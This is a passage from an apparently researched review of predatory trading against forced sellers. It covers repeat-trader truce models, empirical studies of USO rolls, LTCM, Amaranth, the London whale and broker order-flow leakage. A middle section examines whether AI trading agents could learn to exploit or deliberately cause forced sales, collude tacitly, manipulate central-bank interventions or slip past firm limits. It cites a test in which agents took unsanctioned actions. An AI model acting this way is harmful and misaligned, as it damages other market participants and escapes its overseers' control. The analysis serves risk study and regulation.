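Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, in *Episodic Liquidity Crises*, give a different reason to expect little predation. Large traders deal with each other repeatedly, and a trader who preys on a forced seller may later be forced to sell too.

In their model, either of two traders may have to sell a block on any given day. The other must end the day with the holding it started with, so it can prey or stay out, but it cannot buy the shares and wait for a recovery. If the two met just once, the trader not forced to sell would always prey. But the predator gains only between half and four-fifths of what the seller loses, because both sell fast at poor prices and the outsiders who trade with them keep the difference. Two traders who expect to take turns in distress are therefore better off leaving each other alone.

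Let G be the predator's gain, L the seller's loss and γ the discount factor. A trader has a chance p₁ of being forced to sell on a given day, and its rival has a chance p₂. If preying once would end the truce for good, the trader holds back when

G ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × [p₁(1 − p₂)L + 2p₁p₂(L − G) − p₂(1 − p₁)G]

The left side is the profit from preying today. The bracket is the average daily value of the truce: the losses the trader avoids when it alone is in trouble, plus the losses it avoids when both traders are, minus the profits it gives up when only its rival is in trouble. Multiplying the bracket by the fraction in front gives the discounted value of the truce over all future days.

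With a loss of 2 and a gain of 1, the truce holds when γ is at least 0.90 if each trader has a 10% chance of distress, or at least 0.57 if each has a 50% chance. If the gain is 1.6 instead, the minimum γ in the 10% case rises to 0.97.

Cushioning also requires both traders to have similar risks of distress. When distress is rare, even a perfectly patient trader will prey on its rival if its own risk is less than G/L times the rival's, where G/L is between a half and four-fifths. A strong bank thus has little reason to spare a weak hedge fund. A fund that is closing down can't cushion a rival's sale later, but the model leaves out this case because both traders always return the next day.

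Large sales break the truce. The gain from preying grows with the square of the sale, since doubling the sale moves the price twice as far on twice as many shares. The future value of the truce doesn't depend on the size of today's sale. Carlin and colleagues therefore let traders spare each other up to a threshold size, D*, prey above it, and resume the truce the next day. Such an arrangement can last if

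2C ∫₀^D* y² f(y) dy ≥ K(D*)²

Here f(y) is the probability density of a forced trade of size y, and the factor of 2 accounts for forced purchases as well as sales. Preying on a trade of size y earns Ky², and C measures the discounted future benefit of restraint on the same scale. In words, the benefit of sparing each other in all forced trades below the threshold must be at least as large as the profit from preying on a sale at the threshold.

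If the sizes follow a normal distribution, C must be at least 4.67 times K. At that minimum, the threshold is 1.37 standard deviations, so traders prey on about 17% of forced trades. These are the largest trades, which are also the most likely to bring down a fund. Trading in several markets makes the truce easier to keep, because a trader who breaks it risks retaliation in all of them. But when a large enough shock ends the truce, predation starts in every market at once.

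A 2004 newspaper report quoted by Carlin and colleagues suggests that such understandings exist. According to the report, Citigroup sold €11 billion of European government bonds within minutes and bought some back at lower prices less than an hour later. Citigroup wasn't necessarily preying on a forced seller, but other bond dealers complained that it had broken an unspoken agreement not to flood the market. Such an agreement protects only its members, and in the model the two traders can still prey on an outsider or charge it up to L for handling its order.

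Carlin and colleagues expect the most restraint in markets where lasting price impact dominates, because predation there costs the traders most as a group. Schöneborn expects the most predation in those markets. They disagree mainly because Schöneborn lets rivals hold the shares past the seller's deadline, while Carlin and colleagues do not.

### A test on an oil fund's monthly trades

The United States Oil Fund (USO) gives investors exposure to the oil price without storing oil. It holds futures contracts, which set a price now for oil delivered in a later month. Before each contract expires, the fund "rolls" its position by selling that contract and buying a later one. The fund publishes the roll dates in advance and its size is public, so any trader can work out roughly what it will sell and when. One trader told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2009 that profiting from these predictable rolls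 was "like taking candy from a baby".

Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2015), in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades*, tested whether traders preyed on the fund. They studied its 12 rolls between March 2008 and February 2009 and compared roll days with other days. They used records of individual orders and regulatory data that identified the account behind each trade. By early 2009 the fund managed more than $4.2 billion, equivalent to over 90 million barrels. Its monthly sale often exceeded the whole market's volume in the two minutes that set the official daily price.

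The temporary price impact of an order imbalance disappeared almost entirely within one minute in the expiring contract and within three minutes in the next one. On roll days the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower, more orders were waiting near the current price, and more accounts were supplying liquidity. The researchers found little or no evidence of predatory strategies. The market was certainly large enough to absorb the trades. *Predatory or Sunshine Trading?*, Goyenko's (2012) discussion of an earlier draft, gives an average of 850 expiring contracts traded per minute on roll days. At 1,000 barrels per contract, 90 million barrels is less than two hours' trading.

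Many of the accounts sold the expiring contract before the roll, then bought it back on the day of the roll and afterwards. This could be predation, since predators also sell first and buy back later. Bessembinder and colleagues count it as supplying liquidity because the traders bought while the fund was selling and so moved part of the selling pressure to the day before. In their model, even a lone trader who does this raises the seller's proceeds, provided the market recovers quickly from the early sales. If several traders compete, the seller gains unless all price impact is permanent.

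The fund still paid to roll, because prices moved against it before each roll by an average of 0.25%, or 3% a year. On $4.2 billion, that is about $10.5 million a month. A fund that replaces its entire holding 12 times a year cannot avoid some cost. Nobody observed a secret roll of the same size for comparison, so the study cannot show directly how much early selling added or saved. Evidence from similar trades is mixed. Bessembinder and colleagues cite Mou, who found large profits from trading ahead of a commodity index's rolls, and Stoll and Whaley, who found little or no price effect.

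The sample includes autumn 2008, so traders were willing to take the other side even during a financial crisis. But USO was not a forced seller in the sense used here. Traders knew the date of its sales well ahead and had no reason to suspect bad news. The fund bought a later contract as it sold the old one, so it wasn't leaving the oil market. Unlike a fund facing a margin call, it had no lender that could make it sell more when the price fell. Bessembinder and colleagues accept that predation can do harm if trades move prices permanently, the market recovers slowly, or the predator trades at nearly the same time as the seller.

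### Does the threat of predation discipline borrowers?

Another defence of predation is that the harm to the forced seller is useful. A fund that borrows heavily to buy hard-to-sell assets keeps the profits in good years. If it could always exit at little cost in bad years, it would have less reason to be careful. Predation is most costly for large positions in illiquid markets, which are the positions that most need discouraging.

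In the truce that Carlin and colleagues describe, traders spare each other only as long as they manage their risks responsibly. The threat of predation appears to affect behavior. Brunnermeier and Pedersen advise funds to hold more liquid assets the more likely their clients are to withdraw money. They also report that JP Morgan Chase and Deutsche Bank developed a stress test for the forced exit of a rival dealer.

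The main reply is that other people bear part of the loss. In 1998 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that selling off the portfolio of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) could cause large losses for its creditors and for traders "not directly involved with LTCM". A pension fund or a cautious rival that owns the same bonds had no say in how much the failing fund borrowed. The fund's managers don't pay for this damage, so the threat of predation doesn't make them consider it. Predation also makes the damage larger.

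The penalty also falls on funds that did not borrow recklessly. A fund may have to sell because its clients panicked or its lender suddenly tightened its terms, and a predator profits just as much from that sale. Predation also disciplines funds only if it costs them money, so the discipline weakens the more often rivals cushion forced sales.

### Where the two camps differ

Depth matters because it determines how quickly new buyers replace those the seller has used up. In oil futures, new buyers arrived within minutes, which left little for a predator to exploit. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's case requires an illiquid market.

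Both sides expect prices to overshoot less as the number of rivals rises. They disagree about whether the seller can be better off when many rivals know about the sale than when it is kept secret. Schöneborn's answer depends on how much of the price impact is temporary, while Brunnermeier and Pedersen's depends on how much spare capacity the rivals have.

The amount of warning before a forced sale affects which rivals the seller faces. A schedule published months ahead gives slower investors time to find the money and prepare to buy. With a margin call, only the fund's lender and a few dealers may know at first, and a seller in a plastic market does worst when only a small group of traders knows about the sale.

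The horizon is the time rivals have left once the sale is over. A trader that must close its position by the evening can't buy in the hope of a recovery next week. Schöneborn describes how a crisis can make this worse. When some traders get into difficulty, others tighten their risk limits, so fewer can trade and those that remain can't hold shares for as long. Predation then becomes more attractive and pushes more traders into distress.

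## Would a profit-maximizing agent learn to exploit distress? The arguments

A rival who hears of a forced sale can profit by selling or by buying, depending on the market. A human trader has to work out which is more profitable, but a learning agent could try both and keep whichever earned more. If its only goal is profit, it has no reason to prefer buying, which helps the seller. People who expect learning agents to become predators rely mainly on this argument. Sceptics reply that an agent would seldom get the chance to try these trades.

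### Hall's "Flo"

*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) is a speech by Jonathan Hall, a former trader who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the UK financial system. The speech is essentially a long thought experiment about two trading programs built on neural networks. "Val" estimates what an asset is worth and buys when it is cheap. "Flo" tries to predict what other traders will do, including what their risk limits, stop-loss rules and mandates will force them to do.

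Suppose a bond already trades below fair value, and a fund will soon have to sell more of it. Val would buy the bond, while Flo would sell it and push the price further below fair value. Selling is also the predator's first step in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model.

Hall's case for Flo starts with fast trading programs, which already predict other traders' orders. They study the list of waiting orders, or send small orders to see how the market responds. Some trade against a large institution at first, then switch to its side once they recognize a persistent order. A neural network might do the same with much more data. If it trained among other agents that responded to its trades, it would also learn how its own behavior changes theirs. It could then learn that sudden imbalances between buyers and sellers are profitable, and Hall asks why it would not act to make them larger or more likely.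 This tendency might stay hidden until a shock arrived.

The last stage, causing forced sales, requires an agent to learn more than the earlier stages do. An agent can exploit forced sales once it can recognise them, but to cause them it must have learned that its own selling can push another trader over a limit.

Agents like Val would cushion a forced sale, but Hall doubts they would stay reliable. As more money follows one successful strategy, firms have to borrow more to maintain their returns. Hall, who started trading in the mid-1990s, compares this with the years before the near-collapse of LTCM. Hall also expects any such program to need a stop-loss limit. A Val that has borrowed heavily and must sell once its losses reach a set limit is a potential forced seller, and Flo could learn where that limit is.

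Hall also worries that agents like Flo may learn to cooperate without being told to. The two predators in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's three-trader market would both earn more if neither bought back early, and agents that could infer each other's trades might learn to wait.

Hall described these as risks from programs that firms might build one day, and said they did not reflect anything visible in the 2024 market. The financial journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time. The committee as a whole had nevertheless taken up the idea by April 2025. A machine-written summary, OECD's *Potential Market Crisis from Autonomous AI Trading Systems* (2025), says the committee warned that autonomous systems might create crises on purpose to raise their profits.

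Hall warned in November 2026 that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The first two dangers were central to Hall's 2024 speech. The third directly affects forced sellers, who need someone ready to buy.

### Selling out of fear and selling for profit

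The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann have argued that AI could make a crisis that used to take days or weeks happen in minutes or hours. When a shock hits, an institution can stay in the market, and perhaps buy, or it can sell and get out. If others are going to sell, the first to do so gets the best price, so an AI system that expects a crisis will sell at once.

An agent in this account sells to protect itself. It needn't know that anyone is in distress, and it may never buy back. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes a similar warning from Breeden that agents could amplify volatility if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers". Such herding hurts a forced seller as much as predation does, because every extra sale lowers the price the seller gets. But it can happen among agents that have learned nothing about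 distress, and traders who sell near the bottom and stay out make no profit from the rebound.

To tell whether an agent has learned predatory trading, researchers would have to check whether it buys back after the forced sale and whether it would have sold at all without a forced seller in the market.

### Brunnermeier on "asymmetric understanding"

Brunnermeier, one of the two economists behind the 2005 model, returned to the subject at the Jackson Hole conference for central bankers in August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) argues that AI agents may come to understand people much better than people can understand them, which the paper calls asymmetric understanding.

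Under asymmetric understanding, one side acts on a view of the world that the other side cannot express in its own concepts. This differs from the familiar problem of asymmetric information, where a fund may know that it is short of cash while its rivals do not, but they all understand what being short of cash means.

Brunnermeier defines understanding relative to a particular question. Let M be a simplified picture of the world, and M′ any more detailed picture that is also correct. M provides understanding if

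‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

for every action or change i that the question covers. Here a is the answer and ε is the error one is willing to tolerate. In words, extra detail would not change the answer enough to matter. Understanding between two parties is asymmetric when one understands in this sense how the other will respond, while the other's best picture of the first is systematically wrong.

By this definition, a forced seller is unusually easy to understand. In the earlier margin-call example, the lender's rule fixes how many shares the fund must sell, regardless of the manager's opinions. The fund, though, may have no idea how an agent will respond to its sale.

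Brunnermeier gives two reasons why agents might gain this advantage. First, language models train on vast amounts of text people have written about themselves, much of it by institutions that have to document and explain their actions. Second, agents can discover strategies that no human has shown them by playing against copies of themselves. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, made one move that professional commentators at first thought was a mistake. Its successor, which learned without any human games, overtook it in three days.

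The paper acknowledges limits to this advantage. People have private and local knowledge that is missing from the training data, and the asymmetry disappears once they work out the logic of a puzzling move. Traders already understand why someone would sell ahead of a forced seller, so an agent that did only this would not be hard to understand. Its advantage would have to come from how it detected or caused the forced sale.

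The agent's effect on other buyers may matter more to a forced seller. Brunnermeier argues that people are reluctant to buy when prices fall for reasons they cannot explain, so markets full of agents that nobody understands would have fewer human buyers to absorb a shock. If half the long-term investors in the 8-share example left, λ would double from 1 to 2, and the predator's gain would double from 32 to 64.

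In another of the paper's scenarios, agents manipulate the central bank. Central banks lend money or buy assets when private buyers disappear. They cannot credibly promise not to intervene, because in a crisis they must decide quickly, often before they can tell whether an institution is insolvent or only short of cash. Agents that had learned how a central bank reacts could arrange their positions to make intervention likely, or set a trap that officials would recognise only afterwards.

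The 8-share example shows how this could add to the reward for preying. Suppose the central bank buys 5 shares if the price ever falls to 100. If the rival waits during the forced sale, the price stops at 108 and the central bank does nothing. If the rival sells its 8 shares, the price reaches 100 and triggers the purchase. If the rival buys its 10 shares before the central bank buys, the price then rises from 110 to 115 and the rival gains another 50. If the central bank buys first, the rival pays 50 more for its shares, which cancels the benefit.

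Brunnermeier presents such scenarios as speculation meant to help the authorities prepare, and thinks the advantages of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

### What an agent would need

An agent could learn to prey on forced sellers, but it would need a signal that a forced sale is under way, training in which its own trades move prices, enough forced sales to learn from, and a horizon long enough to include buying back what it sold.

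The signal only needs to be a pattern that usually comes before more selling, such as heavy orders from one source that keep arriving as the price drops. It does not have to identify the fund or explain its troubles. Hall mentions other clues that human traders use, including the dates when funds rebalance and how trend-following funds respond to changes in volatility. The signal can be wrong quite often and still be useful, because the predator gains much more from a genuine forced sale than it loses from a false alarm.

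An agent trading real money sees how the market responds to its trades, but in a simulator it sees a response only if the designer has included one. That response largely determines what the agent learns. A lone agent would learn that selling is profitable if its price impact lasts, as in the 8-share example, but that buying is profitable in Schöneborn's elastic market, where most of the price drop disappears when the selling stops.

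### A learner that looks one step ahead, or two

The 8-share example also shows why the horizon matters. A learning agent in the rival's place would start with 8 shares, worth 928 at the starting price of 116. It acts once during the forced sale, when it can either sell all 8, wait or buy 2, and once afterwards, when it buys whatever it needs to hold 10 shares. Its reward at each step is the change in its wealth, with its shares valued at the current market price (marking to market).

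| | Sells 8 | Waits | Buys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held when the forced sale ends | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Price when the forced sale ends | 100 | 108 | 110 |
| Wealth when the forced sale ends | 864 | 864 | 874 |
| First reward | −64 | −64 | −54 |
| Wealth after the rebound | 914 | 882 | 874 |
| Second reward | +50 | +18 | 0 |

When the forced sale ends, buying looks best. The agent has paid 226 for 2 shares that are now worth 220, but its purchase has kept the price at 110 instead of 108, which adds 16 to the value of its other 8 shares. Selling comes out ahead only after the rebound.

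The agent values each choice as the first reward plus γ times the second:

- Selling is worth −64 + 50γ.
- Waiting is worth −64 + 18γ.
- Buying is worth −54.

When the discount factor γ is zero, the agent buys, which helps the forced seller. Selling is better for the agent than buying when 50γ is more than 10, so when γ is above 0.2. Waiting is better than buying when γ is above 0.56, but it is never better than selling.

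A discount factor above 0.2 is an easy condition to meet here because a single step covers the whole forced sale. Real agents act much more often. If the gain came n steps later, the condition would be γⁿ > 0.2, which allows a delay of up to 31 steps with a discount factor of 0.95 and 160 steps with 0.99. An agent that acts every second with γ at 0.95 would ignore a rebound more than about half a minute away. If it acted once an hour, it would take account of a rebound several days away.

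The agent also needs practice. Suppose every entry in its Q-learning table starts at zero, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.95. Suppose also that it tries the three actions equally often and always buys back up to 10 shares. The entry for buying is highest at first, because the agent has not yet learned the value of holding cash when the price is 100. The entry for selling becomes the highest after six tries of each action, or 18 forced sales. This result is for a market with no news, no other rivals and identical forced sales.

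### The sceptics' case, and the replies

**Recorded prices do not respond to the agent.** A firm may train an agent on records of past trading in which the agent took no part. When the agent simulates selling 8 shares, the recorded price stays the same, so it seems impossible for the agent to learn how its selling would affect the price.

In the 8-share example, this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Suppose the record covers a forced sale during which the rival waited, so the price falls from 116 to 108. An agent that sells 8 shares during the replay gets an average of 112 and ends the sale with 896. It would end with 864 if it waited and 856 if it bought 2 shares, so it would choose to sell even with γ at zero. If it then buys the 8 shares back at 108, it records a gain of 32 over waiting. A real predator would gain the same amount, because its own price impact cancels out of its profit.

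The replay is misleading in markets where price impact is partly temporary, because the agent's own hurried selling would get it worse prices than the record shows. An agent also cannot learn to cause a forced sale from a fixed record. In the earlier bear-raid example, the fund fails only because its rival sells 8 shares. If the record does not contain those sales, the fund survives whatever the agent does in the replay. An agent can therefore learn from historical data to exploit distress but not to induce it, and inducing it is the more alarming part of Hall's argument.

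**Crises are rare.** Danielsson and Uthemann worry about AI, but they also stress that crises are infrequent and differ from one another, which leaves little to learn from. Random news makes learning harder. If news typically moves the price by 10 while the predator is out of the market, it changes the result on 8 shares by 80, compared with an average gain of 32. The average of n attempts has a typical error of 80/√n, so the predator needs 25 attempts for the gain to be twice the error. One market might not produce 25 comparable forced sales in a decade.

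In the meantime, the agent might also learn to buy whenever prices dip, if it was trained in years when every dip recovered. Its buying would then soften the price drops caused by forced sales. Brunnermeier imagines a similar case, in which a program trained during decades of falling interest rates learns to hold long-term bonds because that kept making money, and goes on holding them when rates rise.

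However, an agent can learn most of the predator's strategy from sales that are not forced. Large institutions regularly spread big orders over hours or days, and selling ahead of those orders takes the same skill. Selling ahead works even better against a forced seller, who cannot stop when the price falls. A simulator can also supply as many forced sales as the designer wants. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England, in a project with the Bank for International Settlements, is already using simulated markets to study AI agents that act as portfolio managers.

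Language models can get around the shortage of examples, since a model trained on text about predatory trading needs to recognise only one opportunity. It may still not use the strategy. Brunnermeier notes that instructions, permissions and monitoring also shape how these agents behave, and expects misaligned goals to arise most naturally in programs that maximise an explicit objective, such as Q-learning traders. A Q-learning trader is thus rewarded for exploiting forced sellers but has few chances to learn how. A language model may have no such incentive unless its developer tells it to maximise profit or trains it further with profit as the reward.

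**Exploration costs money.** Suppose a forced sale takes place on one trading day in 250, and an agent experiments by selling 8 shares on one day in 20, chosen at random. An experiment will fall on the day of a forced sale about once in 5,000 trading days, or 20 years. By then the agent will have made 250 experimental sales. If each share costs 1 to trade, selling 8 shares and buying them back costs 16, so the experiments will have cost 4,000 in total. No firm would let an agent keep spending that much to find one opportunity worth 32.

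Firms have cheaper options, however. An agent could experiment only when selling was unusually heavy, or do all its experimenting in a simulator. Q-learning can also use other people's experience, because each update needs only a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A bank could therefore train an agent on the records of its own human traders. Those records include the market's response to the trades, unlike a replay of market prices with imaginary trades added. If some of the traders had preyed on forced sellers, the agent could learn from their profits.

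**Firms limit risk.** Hall says that trading firms share many of the regulators' concerns about unpredictable programs and are therefore cautious. Limits on losses or sales can prevent predation or make it less profitable. In the two-step example, the predatory agent is down 64 when the forced sale ends, so a rule that shut it down after a loss of 60 would stop it from buying back. An agent that had bought 2 shares instead would be down only 54 and could keep trading. Limiting the predatory agent's sales to 2 shares would cut the gain from preying from 32 to 8.

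But each firm's limits apply only to that firm. Zhao's traders in leveraged funds are each too small to move the price, yet together they prey on the fund. Loss limits can also create forced sellers, and Hall worries that many programs with similar stop-loss rules could sell at the same time.

Agents might also find ways around the limits. In its November 2026 report, the Bank of England said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Brunnermeier describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The test provides little evidence about a trading program whose orders must pass through separate controls, because it concerned hacking and the institute had disabled some of the safeguards.

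**The technology is far off.** In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an interest in the answer, but the UK survey also suggests that firms are holding back. Business Quarter reports that 46% of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services in general, so the shares for trading may be lower.

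Breeden gives a reason to doubt forecasts based on today's technology. The length of the software tasks that leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. By June 2026, Breeden suspected that the pace had increased again. Trading is a different task from writing software, and a firm may have a capable model for years before it trusts it with money. Trading practice has changed, though. In a 2024 speech, Hall cited an AFM survey in which trading firms mostly used simple statistical methods, although most thought reinforcement learning was promising. By 2026, AFM was describing brokers that used self-learning models to split up and route large orders.

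Predation also does not require the kind of autonomous trader those practitioners had in mind. An execution program might have the sole job of raising a holding from 8 shares to 10 as cheaply as possible. If a forced sale begins and the program's designer lets it sell while filling a buy order, preying on the forced seller is the cheapest way to do that job. If it may only buy, its best option is to wait until the forced seller has finished.

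## What has happened to forced sellers in real markets

People, and programs that follow fixed rules, have had many chances to prey on forced sellers. To show that they did, a researcher needs to know whether the seller was forced to sell, what rivals knew, and whether those rivals also sold and then bought back. There is good evidence from the famous collapses of what rivals knew but poor evidence of what they traded, while statistical studies usually have good evidence of the trades and poor evidence of what rivals knew.

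### Three positions that rivals knew about

According to MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, Long-Term Capital Management had $126 billion of assets in August 1997, of which $6.7 billion was its own capital. The fund looked for similar assets whose prices had diverged, bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one short. One typical trade was a $5 billion position backed by about $100–125 million of capital. Such a trade makes money if the fund can hold it long enough, because the prices must eventually converge.

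Russia defaulted in mid-August 1998, investors rushed into US Treasury bonds, and the price gaps that LTCM had bet would narrow grew wider. On 2 September the fund told its investors that it had lost 44% in August, and the news leaked to the press immediately. Its clearing broker, Bear Stearns, made at least two margin calls, on 10 and 21 September. A group of banks put in $3.625 billion on 28 September. Rivals knew that the fund had sold Treasury bonds short and would have to buy them back. This made it a forced buyer in that market, so a predator would buy first and sell later.

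Much of the evidence that other firms preyed on Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) is testimony. Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote a *Business Week* article that accused Goldman Sachs and other firms dealing with LTCM of selling what it needed to sell. John Meriwether, the fund's founder, said that the trades the market knew about caused the trouble and that the others recovered quickly. He had an interest in blaming others, and the well-known trades may also have been the ones that many other funds copied. InvestmentNews' *Bailout bunch draws ire of own investors* quotes an anonymous hedge fund manager who complained that the banks that rescued LTCM had seen its positions and would trade ahead of them.

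Amaranth, a Connecticut hedge fund with about $9 billion, lost about $6 billion in September 2006 on natural gas futures. It had bet that gas for winter delivery would become more expensive relative to gas for other months. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), found that the fund had at times held about 40% of the outstanding winter contracts on the New York Mercantile Exchange. JPMorgan cleared Amaranth's trades, so it could see the positions and the margin due on them. Other firms learned that Amaranth needed to sell when it offered them positions in mid-September. On 20 September JPMorgan and the hedge fund Citadel took over Amaranth's energy positions at a steep discount.

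Traders on the other side of Amaranth's bet made large profits, but they may simply have thought that winter gas was overpriced. A firm that buys a failing fund's whole portfolio supplies liquidity, however little it pays. The public record shows that rivals profited from the collapse, but it contains much weaker evidence on whether any of them sold to deepen it.

The "London whale" was a trader at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. In early 2012 the office sold insurance against defaults by large US companies through contracts on a credit index. The same Senate subcommittee reported in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. The sales made insurance on the index unusually cheap compared with insurance on the individual companies in it. Hedge funds noticed and bought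 the index insurance, and one manager, Boaz Weinstein, recommended the trade at a conference in February. The press identified the seller in early April. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

There is little doubt that rivals traded against the whale. It is less clear that the whale was a forced trader, because no lender could make JPMorgan close the position, and its managers chose to get out. Until they did, the hedge funds were supplying liquidity by buying the insurance the whale wanted to sell. They gained a predator's advantage only when the bank started buying insurance back and other traders knew how much it needed.

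### What floor traders did during the LTCM crisis

Cai (2003), in *Was There Front Running During the LTCM Crisis?*, tested the allegations using records of more than five million transactions in Treasury bond futures at the Chicago Board of Trade in 1998. Each record gives the time, the price, a code for each trader and clearing firm, and whether the trader was acting for a customer or for a personal account. The codes conceal LTCM's name, so Cai looked for clearing firms whose customers had bought heavily in September and found one, coded PI7, whose customers made huge purchases around the margin calls.

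Cai then asked whether floor traders bought for themselves shortly before these customers did. One version of the test estimates

F(t) = α + Σ βᵢ C(t + i) + Σ γᵢ O(t + i) + error, for i = 1 to 4

Here F(t) is the floor traders' net buying in minute t, C(t + i) is net buying by PI7's customers i minutes later, and O(t + i) is net buying by all other customers. Cai first removed the regular patterns in each series, so β and γ don't merely reflect the tendency of buying to follow buying. A positive β₁ means floor traders tended to buy one minute before PI7's customers.

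Between 2 September and 15 October, for every 100 contracts that PI7's customers bought, floor traders bought about 15 one minute before and 9 two minutes before. For every 100 that other customers bought, floor traders bought about 3 in each of those minutes. Cai found no sign that floor traders bought ahead of PI7's customers in the first half of 1998.

Most of this was anticipatory trading, not front-running as defined here, despite the paper's title. The 29 floor traders who handled orders for PI7's customers showed no sign of trading ahead of those orders. The pattern came from the 301 who took the other side of the orders at least once and owed PI7's customers no duty. They could watch PI7's brokers in the pit, and Cai suggests that noise, faces and gestures revealed the orders. The published version, *Trader Exploitation of Order Flow Information during the LTCM Crisis* (Cai, 2009),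 uses the term "anticipatory trading".

Trading ahead stopped being profitable after the rescue. Before 28 September, floor traders who dealt more often with PI7 tended to earn larger abnormal profits, but afterwards they tended to do worse. As a group, the floor traders lost more in October than they had gained in September. They had kept buying ahead of PI7's customers, perhaps because they expected LTCM to go on closing its positions, and prices fell sharply between 7 and 9 October.

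The study's main weakness is that Cai had to infer which customer was LTCM. PI7 had other customers, and Cai chose it partly because its customers' purchases closely tracked the price. The profit figures also assume that every floor trader started each day with no position, which may be wrong for a period when many expected prices to keep rising.

### When a broker knows that a fund is selling

A fund can't sell through a broker without revealing part of its order. In *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage*, Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues (2018) studied whether this information reaches the broker's other clients. In records of trades by US institutions from 1999 to 2014, they found 385 cases in which a manager sold at least ten stocks unusually fast for at least five days in a row. These sales averaged $377 million each. Prices fell by 0.83% on average over the first five days and recovered within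 about twenty, which suggests that the sales didn't reflect bad news about the companies.

The average selling fund used 29 brokers to hide its intentions. Barbon and colleagues call a broker "aware" if it handled sales by the fund equal to more than 2% of a stock's average daily trading volume. On average, fewer than two brokers per sale met this test. They calculated how much more likely a client was to sell than to buy while the fund was selling. This difference was 11 to 20 percentage points higher for trades through aware brokers than through other brokers. Part of the comparison was between trades in the same stock on the same day, so public news about the stock cannot explain the difference.

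An aware broker's best clients also started selling earlier, on the second day of the sale on average, while the average predator started on the third. Trading on the information earned about 0.25% over ten days, and the average predator made about $280,000 per sale. The fund's trades moved prices about 40% more when they went through aware brokers.

One day after the sale, the predators had also bought back about 30% of what they had sold, compared with 3% on ordinary days, and after a month they had bought back about half. The other half was not predatory trading in the full sense. Barbon and colleagues suggest that some of these managers already wanted to sell, and that others wrongly took the falling price as a sign of bad news.

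A scandal in September 2003 provided a cleaner test. New York's attorney general accused fund companies of allowing illegal late trading, and investors withdrew money from 27 fund families for reasons unrelated to the merits of the stocks those families owned. Outsiders knew about the withdrawals, but only the families' brokers could see which stocks the families were selling on a given day. After the scandal broke, those brokers' other clients became about 6 percentage points more likely to sell the same stock as the families on the same day.

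However, nobody observed a broker passing on a tip. The 40% figure is also hard to interpret, because brokers count as aware when they handle a large part of the sale, and large orders move prices more even when no one leaks them. An earlier version of *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage* gave different estimates, putting the predators' profit at 50 basis points (0.5%) or more and reporting that the fund's selling costs almost doubled.

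The study also offers some evidence on the truce between repeat traders that Carlin and colleagues described. More than 60% of the victims were preyed on only once, so they had little chance to detect the leak or retaliate. Funds among a broker's best clients faced less predation when they had to sell. Of the funds that were forced to sell, 40% had also preyed on someone else at least once.

### Sales that outsiders could predict

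Traders can predict some forced sales without a tip. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite the Brady Report on the 1987 stock market crash, which described institutions selling mechanically under portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares as prices fall. Other institutions sold in anticipation of these sales, which set off further mechanical selling.

Mutual funds' forced sales are predictable because investors withdraw money from funds that have performed badly, and the funds must then sell shares from holdings they have already published. Coval and Stafford had calculated that a trader could earn about 10% a year by short selling the stocks that distressed funds were likely to sell. Chen, Hanson and colleagues (2008), in *Do Hedge Funds Profit From Mutual-Fund Distress?*, looked for signs that anyone was doing this.

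One study compared hedge fund returns from 1994 to 2006 with the severity of withdrawals from mutual funds each month. When mutual fund distress was one standard deviation higher, hedge funds that buy and short shares earned about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more that month. Hedge funds specialising in bonds or in broad economic trends did not benefit. The timing of the extra return suggests that the hedge funds were not simply helping by buying the shares cheaply. Prices took roughly 18 months to recover from the forced sales, so buyers should have profited mostly in later quarters, but the hedge funds earned the extra return at about the time of the distress.

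Chen and colleagues also examined short interest, the proportion of a company's shares that traders have sold short. Before a quarter in which distressed funds sold a stock heavily, its short interest was about 19% above its usual level (for example, 2.7% of shares instead of 2.3%). The increase built up over about six months. The study controlled for sales by all mutual funds, so short sellers weren't merely acting on the same news as fund managers in general.

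The main weakness is that public data do not identify the short sellers, so the hedge funds that earned more may not have been the traders who sold those stocks. Much of the variation behind the result on hedge fund returns also comes from large swings in withdrawals between 1998 and 2000.

Shive and Yun (2013), in *Are mutual funds sitting ducks?*, used quarterly reports of institutions' holdings to measure trading ahead of mutual funds. When investors' deposits or withdrawals were going to make mutual funds trade 1% of a stock's volume next quarter, hedge funds and similar institutions traded 0.29–0.45% of volume this quarter in anticipation. Hedge funds that did this one standard deviation more earned about 0.9% a year more after adjusting for risk. Mutual funds whose trades were anticipated one standard deviation more earned 0.07–0.15% a year less.

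The effect was stronger when mutual funds had to publish their holdings every quarter. That supports the view that disclosure helps rivals, although markets may have changed in other ways when the rules did. Quarterly reports also omit short positions and any position that a trader opens and closes within the quarter, which are large gaps for a study of predation. Some of the trades are purchases rather than forced sales, because funds that receive new money have to buy.

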